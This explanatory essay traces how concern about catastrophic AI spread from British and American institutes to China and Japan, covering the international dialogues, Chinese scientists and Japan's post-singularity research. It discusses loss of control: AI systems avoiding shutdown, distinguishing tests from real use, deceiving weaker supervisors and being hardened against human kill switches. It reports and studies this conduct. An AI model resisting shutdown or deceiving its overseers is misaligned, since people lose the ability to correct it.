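# How concern about catastrophic AI spread to institutions outside the English-speaking world

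## The concern, the network it came from, and the routes it took

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. Its extreme end is existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In the 2000s and 2010s, most of the people who worked on these dangers full time belonged to a small network of institutes and donors in Britain and the United States. Since 2023, governments well outside that network have joined this work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that began with a mandate from a 2023 summit in Britain. Nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies advised its writers, including nominees from Brazil, China, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya and Rwanda.

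### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and an AI system makes it easier. The usual example is a novice who wants to build a biological weapon but lacks the expertise. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give such a person meaningful help.

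AI can cause harm even if no one intends it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can make a mistake in a hospital or a power grid before anyone has time to step in.

Loss of control, a less familiar idea, is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The standard argument for taking it seriously rests on two theses that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute formalised, as Sandberg recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not have decent goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. If both theses hold, a capable system with slightly wrong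 goals has a reason to resist correction, and a more capable system is more likely to succeed. The argument doesn't assume that the system is malicious or conscious. Researchers who try to prevent this outcome work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities to escape human control. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Their evidence predates December 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

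Bias, surveillance and job loss differ from catastrophic risks. A hiring program that marks down women, or a camera network that tracks a minority, harms identifiable people now, often while working as its owner intends. Researchers can count such cases, whereas the evidence for some catastrophic risks consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Separate groups of researchers formed around the two sets of problems, and they compete for money and government attention. The division between the two sets is not fixed. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, but kept a chapter on jobs.

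Some of the vocabulary changes meaning from place to place, so a ministry's announcement of a programme on "AI safety" does not by itself show which danger the ministry means. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread use, including unemployment, while European Union law uses it for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may therefore concern runaway systems, cyberattacks or forbidden political content.

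### The founding network

Fear of machines escaping control is older than any organisation devoted to it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety*, warned in 1960 that machines came closer to dominance as they grew more efficient. The later network added an organised effort, with paid staff and a reading list.

In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to alignment. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and based in Berkeley, calls for a halt to all AI development until someone solves alignment.

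The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005. For the first few years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. The institute turned to AI almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the argument to a general audience. The institute closed in April 2024 after a long dispute with its faculty. This account draws on a history by Sandberg, who worked there and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

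The Future of Life Institute launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. Its board includes the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had helped start a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In January 2015 the institute brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, according to its *Our history*. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research the same month.

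The largest steady funder was Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began funding work on AI safety in 2015, and it gave the Oxford institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It has helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away $4 billion, but that total covers all causes, from malaria to farm animals, so it is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

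These organisations shared people as well as donors. Yudkowsky spoke at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks in 2008, and a group blog that the Oxford institute helped to start grew into LessWrong, the forum where much of the early debate took place. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the wider community sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prizes. Many of its members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Close ties let a few dozen people build the field, but they also have a drawback, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn of an intellectual monoculture. By the time newcomers in Nairobi or Chengdu encountered the field, its vocabulary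 and priorities were already set.

Several of the founders were not native speakers of English. Bostrom and Tegmark come from Sweden and Tallinn from Estonia. But the books and forums were in English, the institutes were in English-speaking countries, and most of the money came from those countries too. One exception was a €2 million grant from the European Research Council to the Oxford institute for a project on uncertainty and precaution.

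Two short documents made the concern public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was far easier to sign and to repeat in other countries than the letter because it asked only for agreement that the risk mattered, not for companies to act.

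### Five routes abroad

- Scientists' exchanges. Researchers from different countries met, wrote papers together and signed joint statements. In October 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a winner of computing's Turing Award, co-wrote a warning about extreme risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
- Texts. *Superintelligence*, research papers and forum posts reached people who had never met a member of the network, some in English and some in translation.
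- Grants. Donors paid for field-building, which means courses, fellowships, groups and events that bring more people to a problem. In an early case, MIRI funded groups around the world between 2013 and 2018 to run their own workshops on alignment.
- Summits. Governments became the hosts in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Seoul, Paris and India followed.
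- Safety institutes. Britain and the United States set up government bodies in 2023 to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Other countries copied the idea, and China has a looser counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association.

The routes differ in how much control the sender keeps. A donor can choose whom to pay and can stop paying, whereas an author has no say in how readers in another country interpret a book.

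### Attention, organisation, obligation

It helps to distinguish three degrees of adoption. Attention means that people discuss the risk, as Chinese and Western computer scientists did at a full-day forum in Beijing in June 2023. Organisation means that a body has staff to work on it, as Britain's institute does. Obligation means that a rule requires someone to act. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

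The grade depends on the danger a rule addresses as well as on its legal form. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but required nothing on catastrophic risk. Sheehan explains that the evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and breaches of citizens' economic and social rights.

| Date | Event |
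|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two co-founders start the institute that becomes MIRI |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford |
| 2014 | The Future of Life Institute opens; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety |
| 2021 | Wen Gao, director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-writes a paper on catastrophic risk, which Sheehan treats as an early sign of concern in China |
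| March and May 2023 | The pause letter and the extinction statement appear |
| November 2023 | China, the United States and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration |
| July 2024 | The Chinese Communist Party's leadership calls for a system to oversee AI safety |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues publish their second report; India hosts the AI Impact Summit |

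### How ideas travel between countries

Political scientists have studied this kind of movement for decades. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Officials who do not understand a technical problem turn to these experts, who explain its causes and consequences, and the officials use the explanation to work out their country's interests. If the experts then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views can outlast the original crisis. Haas argued, however, that how far governments follow expert advice still depends on the distribution of power between states.

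Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, examined how local actors adapt foreign ideas to fit what people around them already believe, a process called localisation. They drop the parts that clash and attach the rest to an existing norm. Acharya compared two proposals that reached ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in the 1990s. "Common security", an idea from Cold War Europe, helped to produce a new security forum for the wider region. A plan to loosen the rule against interfering in other members' affairs produced only some weak policy instruments, because local advocates could not reconcile it with a norm that members valued highly. Localisation is more likely where older norms are strong, where the new idea adds to the authority of those who adopt it, and where its local advocates are respected and not seen as agents of outsiders. Haas's account leads one to expect the same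 beliefs in different capitals, whereas Acharya's suggests that people there may use the same words for different beliefs.

### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for the spread of concern about catastrophic AI. More than one can be true, even in the same country, but they differ on who first raised the subject, what those people meant by it and what they did afterwards.

The simplest explanation is that scientists spread the concern. If so, it should appear first among researchers with foreign colleagues, stay roughly the same in content, and reach official documents only later, through advisers.

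Others hold that the concern had local roots. If so, Chinese and Japanese writers should have reached similar worries from their own traditions and debates, either before the imported texts arrived or without relying on them. The concern should also persist through a break in contact with the West.

A more sceptical explanation is that states adopted the language of catastrophic AI risk for their own purposes. Sheehan notes that China had reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not its leaders feared catastrophe, because signing kept it involved in international rule-making. If this explanation is right, official language would follow political advantage and stay vague about frontier AI, and developers would have to change little.

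The last explanation is that the agenda serves rich countries. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI companies, that they designed their safety frameworks internally rather than through public consultation and left out harms to Black people. Applied to states, the argument implies that governments without large AI industries will accept the invitation and then try to shift the discussion to access, skills and fairness. There is a hint of this in the foreword that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote for Bengio and colleagues. It ties safety in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean) to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

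## The view that scientists carried the concern into China

China offers the strongest support for the claim that scientists spread the concern, because professors there have an established way to advise the government. Sheehan observes that academics sit on the state's advisory bodies and that officials consult them on policy, whereas in the United States company executives often dominate the debate. Chinese company heads are less inclined to argue in public and have less power to shape public debate. A few professors who took catastrophic risk seriously could therefore have more influence on policy in Beijing than a similar group could in Washington.

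Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, give the fullest version of the argument. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Their account and Sheehan's together describe four steps:

1. A senior Chinese academic meets foreign colleagues who worry about catastrophic risk.
2. They publish a joint paper or statement.
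3. The joint text makes the subject respectable in China and adds to the academic's standing there.
4. Officials who need advice on frontier AI turn to that academic, who by now has a diagnosis and some proposals to offer.

Singer and colleagues call the people at the centre of this process policy entrepreneurs, people who devote time and standing to getting government to adopt an idea. They resemble Haas's epistemic community, except that Chinese academics are already partly inside the state. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities follow national goals. This gives academics more direct access to policymakers, but makes it harder for them to press a point that the leadership does not want to hear.

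### Gao's paper and the Beijing forum

The laboratory director Wen Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The paper considered an intelligence explosion, in which a system repeatedly improves its own design until it far surpasses human ability. It argued that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" unless people prepared technical countermeasures.

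Sheehan points out that these arguments were already familiar abroad, and that the paper mattered because of who wrote it. Gao was a dean at Peking University and sat on several high-level advisory bodies. When Sheehan wrote in 2024, Gao was also the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, a group of the Party's most senior officials. The session is good evidence of access, but we can't tell from it whether Gao spoke about catastrophe there. Gao didn't press the point with much urgency afterward, and at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 described AGI as a distant possibility.

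Singer and colleagues trace the concern in China to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Formal dialogues with Western researchers began only in 2023, so they cannot have created the concern, though they may have spread it and made it a higher priority. Informal contact began earlier. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, spent thirty years at American universities before joining Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. But Yao left the United States a year before Bostrom founded the Oxford institute, and Yao began to mention AI safety in talks only around 2020, so he probably encountered the modern form of the argument in China.

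The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the subject a much larger audience. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, hosted the June 2023 forum with Western scientists. The academy's dean and a former president of the search company Baidu also spoke publicly about the risks that year. Exchange with foreigners only partly explains the concern, since anyone who had used the new chatbots had a reason to wonder what would come next. The foreign guests had more influence on how people framed the worry than on whether they worried. Much of the Chinese technical work that followed addressed alignment and other standard problems in the field, and it often built on research from Western universities.

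### Yao and Xue

Yao and Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, helped the cause in different ways. Yao brought prestige. The undergraduate programme known as the Yao Class has produced founders of leading Chinese AI companies, and Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. In July 2024 Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

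Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's expert committee that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control. In October 2023, Xue, Yao and their co-authors warned about extreme risks from AI and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The journal *Science* published the warning in May 2024.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

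Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the main regular meeting between Chinese and Western scientists on catastrophic risk. These are Track 2 talks, in which participants do not formally represent their governments. The founding network did much of the organising. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) records that the non-profit FAR.AI ran the first meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy conferences in England. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the later ones.

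The table lists the four meetings up to 2025. Its counts of signatories include the organisers' own staff and come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Another list by the organisers, in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, adds one name to each of the first three meetings.

| Meeting | Signatories | What the statement asked for |
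|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | 19, of whom 4 worked at Chinese institutions | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24, of whom 13 did | A ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
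| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31, of whom 11 did | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies; stronger safety guarantees from developers; money for safety research and for ways to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32, of whom 15 did | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring; red lines that an international body can help to verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |

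The statements became more specific after the first meeting, and the Chinese group began to include people closer to industry and government. Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Zhipu, signed in Beijing. Two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists took their statements directly to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm".

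Scientists who sign a joint statement may still differ in emphasis. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes remarks from the first meeting, in which Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research and Yao for a global effort. Bengio and Russell went further and wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they train or release a system. Four quotations in a press release are thin evidence, but any later policy would have to resolve the difference between funding research and restricting companies.

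Ideas also spread from China to other countries. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that governments should pay for risk assessment tools and share them widely. Two months later the scientists in Venice built their joint statement around the same phrase. If they took it from the paper, Chinese participants were helping to set the agenda as well as bringing it back to China.

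The organisers base their hopes on a Cold War precedent. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty and several later agreements. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the magazine is not a neutral source. The comparison is still useful for judging how long such talks may take. Governments signed the test ban in 1963, six years after Pugwash first met, so the lack of a treaty after three years of AI dialogues is weak evidence about whether they will succeed.

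### Concordia AI, a broker in both directions

Much of the routine contact between the two sides goes through Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation led by its founder, Brian Tse. It brings foreign experts and their ideas into China, mainly by organising discussions. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists Bengio, Xue and the American scholar Alondra Nelson among the speakers at the organisation's 2026 forum in Shanghai.

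Concordia also explains China to foreigners. Its newsletter covers Chinese policy and research in English, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia joined the writing team of the first *International AI Safety Report*. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation went to San Francisco in October 2026 to brief OpenAI's technical staff. This work matters to the scientists' argument because Western researchers are more likely to cooperate if they believe somebody in China shares their worry, and Chinese advocates can then point to foreign partners.

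Concordia's surveys of the field show rapid growth. *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety per month over the previous half-year and named 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and named 28 key groups.

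The first figure is an average, while the later ones are single months, which conference deadlines can inflate. AI research of every kind has grown, so a higher count does not mean that safety's share has risen. Concordia also decides which papers and groups to include, and it has an interest in showing a growing field. Even so, counting methods alone are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise in two years.

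Of the 28 groups, 20 are at universities. That fits the claim that academics carried the concern, but funding is also a reason. Nick Corvino, whose essay EconoTimes cites, writes that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". A young researcher with this interest has few options besides a university or a state laboratory.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

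The scientists' clearest institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The idea took shape after Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley. Singer and colleagues found no sign of a plan for a Chinese institute until the Beijing academy's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments from Max Tegmark and supported creating one. A month later the Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, which some took as encouragement.

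Several groups then competed for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the association's later Chinese name.

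The association launched publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covers January to March, reports the launch. Some accounts give June, but that is when Singer and colleagues published their study. The event's hosts were a Tsinghua institute that Xue directs and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

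The association is a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include:

- Tsinghua University, which supplies its address, its telephone number and many of its experts
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little background in AI

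Singer and colleagues suggest that the last of these may provide administrative support, or may be there to represent economic development among the many advocates of safety. A coalition also let the government avoid choosing one of the rival bidders.

The association doesn't test models itself. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute, which does test models, started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. Some of the association's members do run tests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes a widely used evaluation platform and a safety benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the members did this work before the association existed. The association added a single point of contact for foreigners, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after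 it in Chinese.

The best-known advocate of the new body was a diplomat, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua. She presented it in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of a safety institute. Fu has signed three of the four dialogue statements, but in the article she disagreed with Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find faults. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, so here the imported concern changed to fit a national interest, as Acharya's account of localisation would predict.

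Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records that the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the plenary, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Singer and colleagues had named the conference in advance as an early test of the association's influence within China. The result was mixed. Premier Li Qiang opened the event and the organisers released a plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

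### Did the scientists cause policy?

Singer and colleagues make the best case for the scientists' influence, but their account of the government's motives weakens it. They think the government backed the association mainly to gain a part in global talks on AI. This was an easy way to do so, since the association placed no duty on any Chinese developer. On this reading, Yao and Xue wanted an institute because they feared catastrophe, but their influence depended on the leadership having its own reason to agree.

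The wish for a seat among the institutes doesn't explain everything, however. France and India announced their own counterparts in January 2025 without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. The institutes' early focus on catastrophe had faded by then, so China could have joined them without mentioning it. Yet the document the association presented in Paris refers to AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The phrase is in the Chinese version too, so it was not only for foreign readers. The versions do differ on what to do about such systems, since the English proposes "early warning thresholds" and the Chinese version mentions only early warning. The scientists' own convictions are the most likely reason for the phrase. Even if others decided whether the association could exist, the scientists seem to have shaped much of what it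 stands for.

It is harder to show that the scientists changed government policy. One method is to trace a distinctive proposal from a scientists' text to an official one. Early warning appears in both, but it is weak evidence of influence because the Party had already used similar language about biological hazards in July 2024. The scientists discussed warning thresholds in Venice that September, the association's launch document included the idea in February 2025, and a Politburo session on AI called for risk warning and emergency response that April. Officials may have been extending their usual approach to disasters to a new technology. A match would be more convincing if the proposal were unusual, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves.

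The organisers' claims of influence have the same weakness. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, includes a statement that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues' results as policy references. Testing that claim would require knowing which results were used in which rules.

If scientists drove policy, it should have tightened as their warnings grew. In the first half of 2023 senior Chinese scientists spoke out more than they ever had, but in July the government issued rules on generative AI that were looser than its own draft, because it wanted economic growth. Those rules are an imperfect test, since they dealt mostly with political content. But the loosening fits the rival explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), that the leadership alternates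 between prioritizing control and growth, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are. Scientists might still matter under this explanation, by having proposals ready for when the leadership becomes more worried.

Selection is also a problem, because the dialogues invite people who already have standing, and their later promotions may owe nothing to the dialogues. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting in 2025. By spring 2026 Zhou was chairing a new standards group on AI safety, and Wei Kai, who had signed the Shanghai statement, was a vice-chair. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for work to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Haas would expect this of an expert network that gains official posts, but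 the head of a state-backed laboratory was a natural choice for the job anyway.

A government draft showing an adviser's changes, or an official's account of why a clause was added, would be stronger evidence than any of this, but very little such material is public so far. Even after dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government had backed the association, and could only suggest the economic planning agency. Without such records, Zhou's standards group may provide the best test. If it adopts a specific limit from the dialogue statements, and that limit slows Chinese developers or raises their expenses, a wish to take part in global talks will not be enough to explain the decision.

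## The view that the concern had local roots in China and Japan

Some Chinese and Japanese researchers were writing about superhuman machines years before the formal dialogues with Western scientists, so foreign colleagues and donors may have strengthened a concern that already existed. Independent origin would mean that people reached the worry without the founding network's texts. Local reworking, a more modest claim, would mean that they took the worry from abroad, then explained it differently or proposed a different remedy.

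### Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo

In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published an article on whether engineers could build a "superbrain". According to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang argued that nothing in principle stops engineers from copying the brain's functions, in hardware or in simulation. He argued that the resulting machine could run without rest, cooperate with any number of others and improve its own design. He thought that by 2025 people would know whether machines could surpass them.

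Bostrom had discussed similar ideas a year earlier, but Huang was more hopeful, suggesting that a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and that humanity might merge into its evolution. Huang admitted that this could be too optimistic: "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". The article is therefore early evidence of interest in superintelligence, but only weak evidence of alarm.

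Huang raised the alarm in 2021, in the paper written with Wen Gao and five others. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Huang signed the 2023 pause letter but has since said that it is better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who helped set up the university's AI research group in 1978, began with the faults of existing systems. Neural networks learn from data instead of following rules written by people, so their behavior is hard to explain or direct. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang said that researchers had expected to lose control only when robots came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

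Zhang used "control" in a broader sense than the standard argument does. A network can be out of control in this sense without having goals or a reason to resist correction. Zhang's main examples were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and in 2022 Zhang dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

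On superintelligence, Zhang has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Huang's 2021 paper also attributed part of the danger to consciousness. So did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said in the China Daily interview *Superintelligence development* (2026) that a superintelligence would develop "autonomous consciousness". The standard argument requires only that an AI have goals and the ability to pursue them. Logogram suggests that Zhang probably means long-term goals, planning and awareness of the situation, which would make the difference partly one of wording. The repeated appeal to consciousness is still a good sign that these researchers did not simply copy the network's argument. It could also mislead them, since a machine that isn't conscious might still resist being shut down.

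### Zhao Tingyang's safety conditions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay on AI in 2018. Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Bostrom's Oxford institute, recommended a translation of it to English readers. As Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, explains, Zhao distinguished near-term worries from the long-term danger of superintelligence. The near-term worries were self-driving cars, unemployment, weaker ties between people, and AI weapons. Zhao regarded superintelligence as an existential risk and asked for three conditions of safety:

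- unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines need not compete for resources
- a kind of bomb inside each AI system that destroys it if it tries to change its own program
- a new world politics based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), Zhao's theory of a single political order that leaves no country outside it

Plentiful energy would remove one cause of conflict, but a system could still have other reasons to avoid shutdown. The bomb would have to work against a system capable of looking for a way around it. The third condition is the most distinctive because it makes safety depend on relations between states as well as on engineering. Zhao has since sounded less sure of any remedy, writing in a recommendation for a colleague's book that Fudan University (2026) published that all the proposed responses "have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective".

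Other Chinese philosophers accepted the danger but were less gloomy about it. Han (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), wrote that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. But Han argued that people also increase their own intellectual powers as they build such machines, and should now consciously direct their own evolution.

### Zeng Yi and mutual adjustment

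Zeng Yi has warned of extinction more openly than the others. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a briefing to the UN Security Council in which Zeng said that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". Zeng thinks the solution lies partly in how people behave. At a discussion hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders in spring 2026, Zeng argued that a future superintelligence may see people as people see ants, and that people who are cruel to weaker creatures cannot expect it to be kinder (transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*). Zeng's institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human society for every one.

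Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues developed this into a research proposal in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). In a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This method stops working once the model understands more than its raters. OpenAI had proposed using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, but the stronger model might deceive its supervisor or have no reason to keep learning from it.

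In their alternative, external automated checks look for conflicts with human values, and people make the final decision. Developers also try to build into the system a sense of self, an ability to infer what others think and feel, and empathy, in the hope that it will come to care about people without being told to. Human values would have to change as well, so people and AI would shape the rules of their shared society together.

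Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the inner part carries a risk, because a system that understands people well can also deceive them well. They would therefore combine empathy with fixed constraints and human oversight. But someone must check that the empathy is real, and that requires the kind of oversight they expect a superintelligence to outgrow. Perhaps for this reason, Zeng also asks for restraint, and at the Sanders event defended a joint call to stop work on superintelligence, arguing that nobody has a proven way to keep it safe.

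### Post-Singularity Symbiosis in Japan

Japan's main programme came from people who, like Yudkowsky in 2000, wanted to build general AI. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative promotes research on human-like AI modelled on the brain's structure. Hiroshi Yamakawa co-founded the initiative in 2015 and became its chair. He had worked at Fujitsu's laboratories and founded an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango.

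In June 2024 Yamakawa, in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), set out a field for the period after machines overtake people, a moment often called the singularity. The proposal rests on three assumptions:

1. Superintelligence is likely to arrive, and stopping its development will be hard.
2. Any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and the hardware that runs it.
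3. People should try to keep their present values as far as they can under those conditions.

Research on AI control aims to keep people able to correct or stop an AI system. Yamakawa asks how people could survive and live well if they lost that power over a superintelligence. The programme therefore studies what a superintelligence might value, how people might influence it, and how human society might adapt. One topic is what people could still offer a superintelligence, and when it would no longer need them.

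The two aims can conflict. A researcher working on control wants a system to stay easy to shut down. Yamakawa suggests making superintelligence more robust against attack, partly by letting it know that people might use weapons against it, or even by bluffing about "kill switches". But Yamakawa warns that such threats could destroy trust between the two sides.

Yamakawa presents the programme as a precaution. If someone finds a way to control superintelligence, or humanity decides not to build it, people may never need the results. Yoshinori Okamoto, a co-author of a later version, commented under Yamakawa's post that the programme still aims to make existential catastrophe less likely, but takes a different approach from alignment.

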